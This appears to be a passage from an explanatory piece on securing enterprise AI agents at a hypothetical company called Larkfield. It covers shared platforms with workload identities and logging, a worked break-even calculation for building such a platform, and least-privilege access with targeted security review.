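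The objection holds for slow procedures, but strong identity doesn't have to be slow. Larkfield could run its agents on a shared platform that signs employees in through single sign-on, issues each agent a workload identity, encrypts its connections and logs its tool calls. An employee who built an agent there would get these protections without asking. At Anthropic, compliance staff who were not engineers built their own agents on an internal platform of this kind, where the security team could see the agents.

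Whether Larkfield should build such a platform itself depends on how many agents it has. Suppose that setting up certificates and logging by hand takes two days per agent, while a platform takes 60 days to build and then one hour per agent. For 200 agents, the platform would take 85 days of work instead of 400. It would break even at 32 agents (60 days ÷ 1.875 days saved per agent), so with three agents Larkfield would do better to set them up by hand or buy a platform. These figures are invented, but building a platform does take a fixed amount of work, which is a greater burden for small companies.

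When a platform already exists, the restricted model saves very little, even for a deployment that meets all four conditions. Larkfield could give the wiki assistant a workload identity and encrypted connections with almost no extra work, and would then have less to fix if somebody later added a calendar connector.

Agents on the same platform can have different permissions. OpenAI notes that the data its workspace agents can reach depends on the permissions in each connected system, the access an administrator has enabled and whose connection the agent uses. An employee could build an agent with a valid identity and connect it to every customer record through a shared account. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations that suffered an attack on their AI models or applications lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40%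 of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, so weak controls were also common among those that hadn't suffered such an attack.

Larkfield could reduce this risk by giving new agents on the platform access only to the handbook. An employee who wanted more would name the data or tool she needed, and the security team would review only that addition. Most requests for a search assistant would then need no review, and the team could spend its time on agents that read customers' tickets or change production systems.
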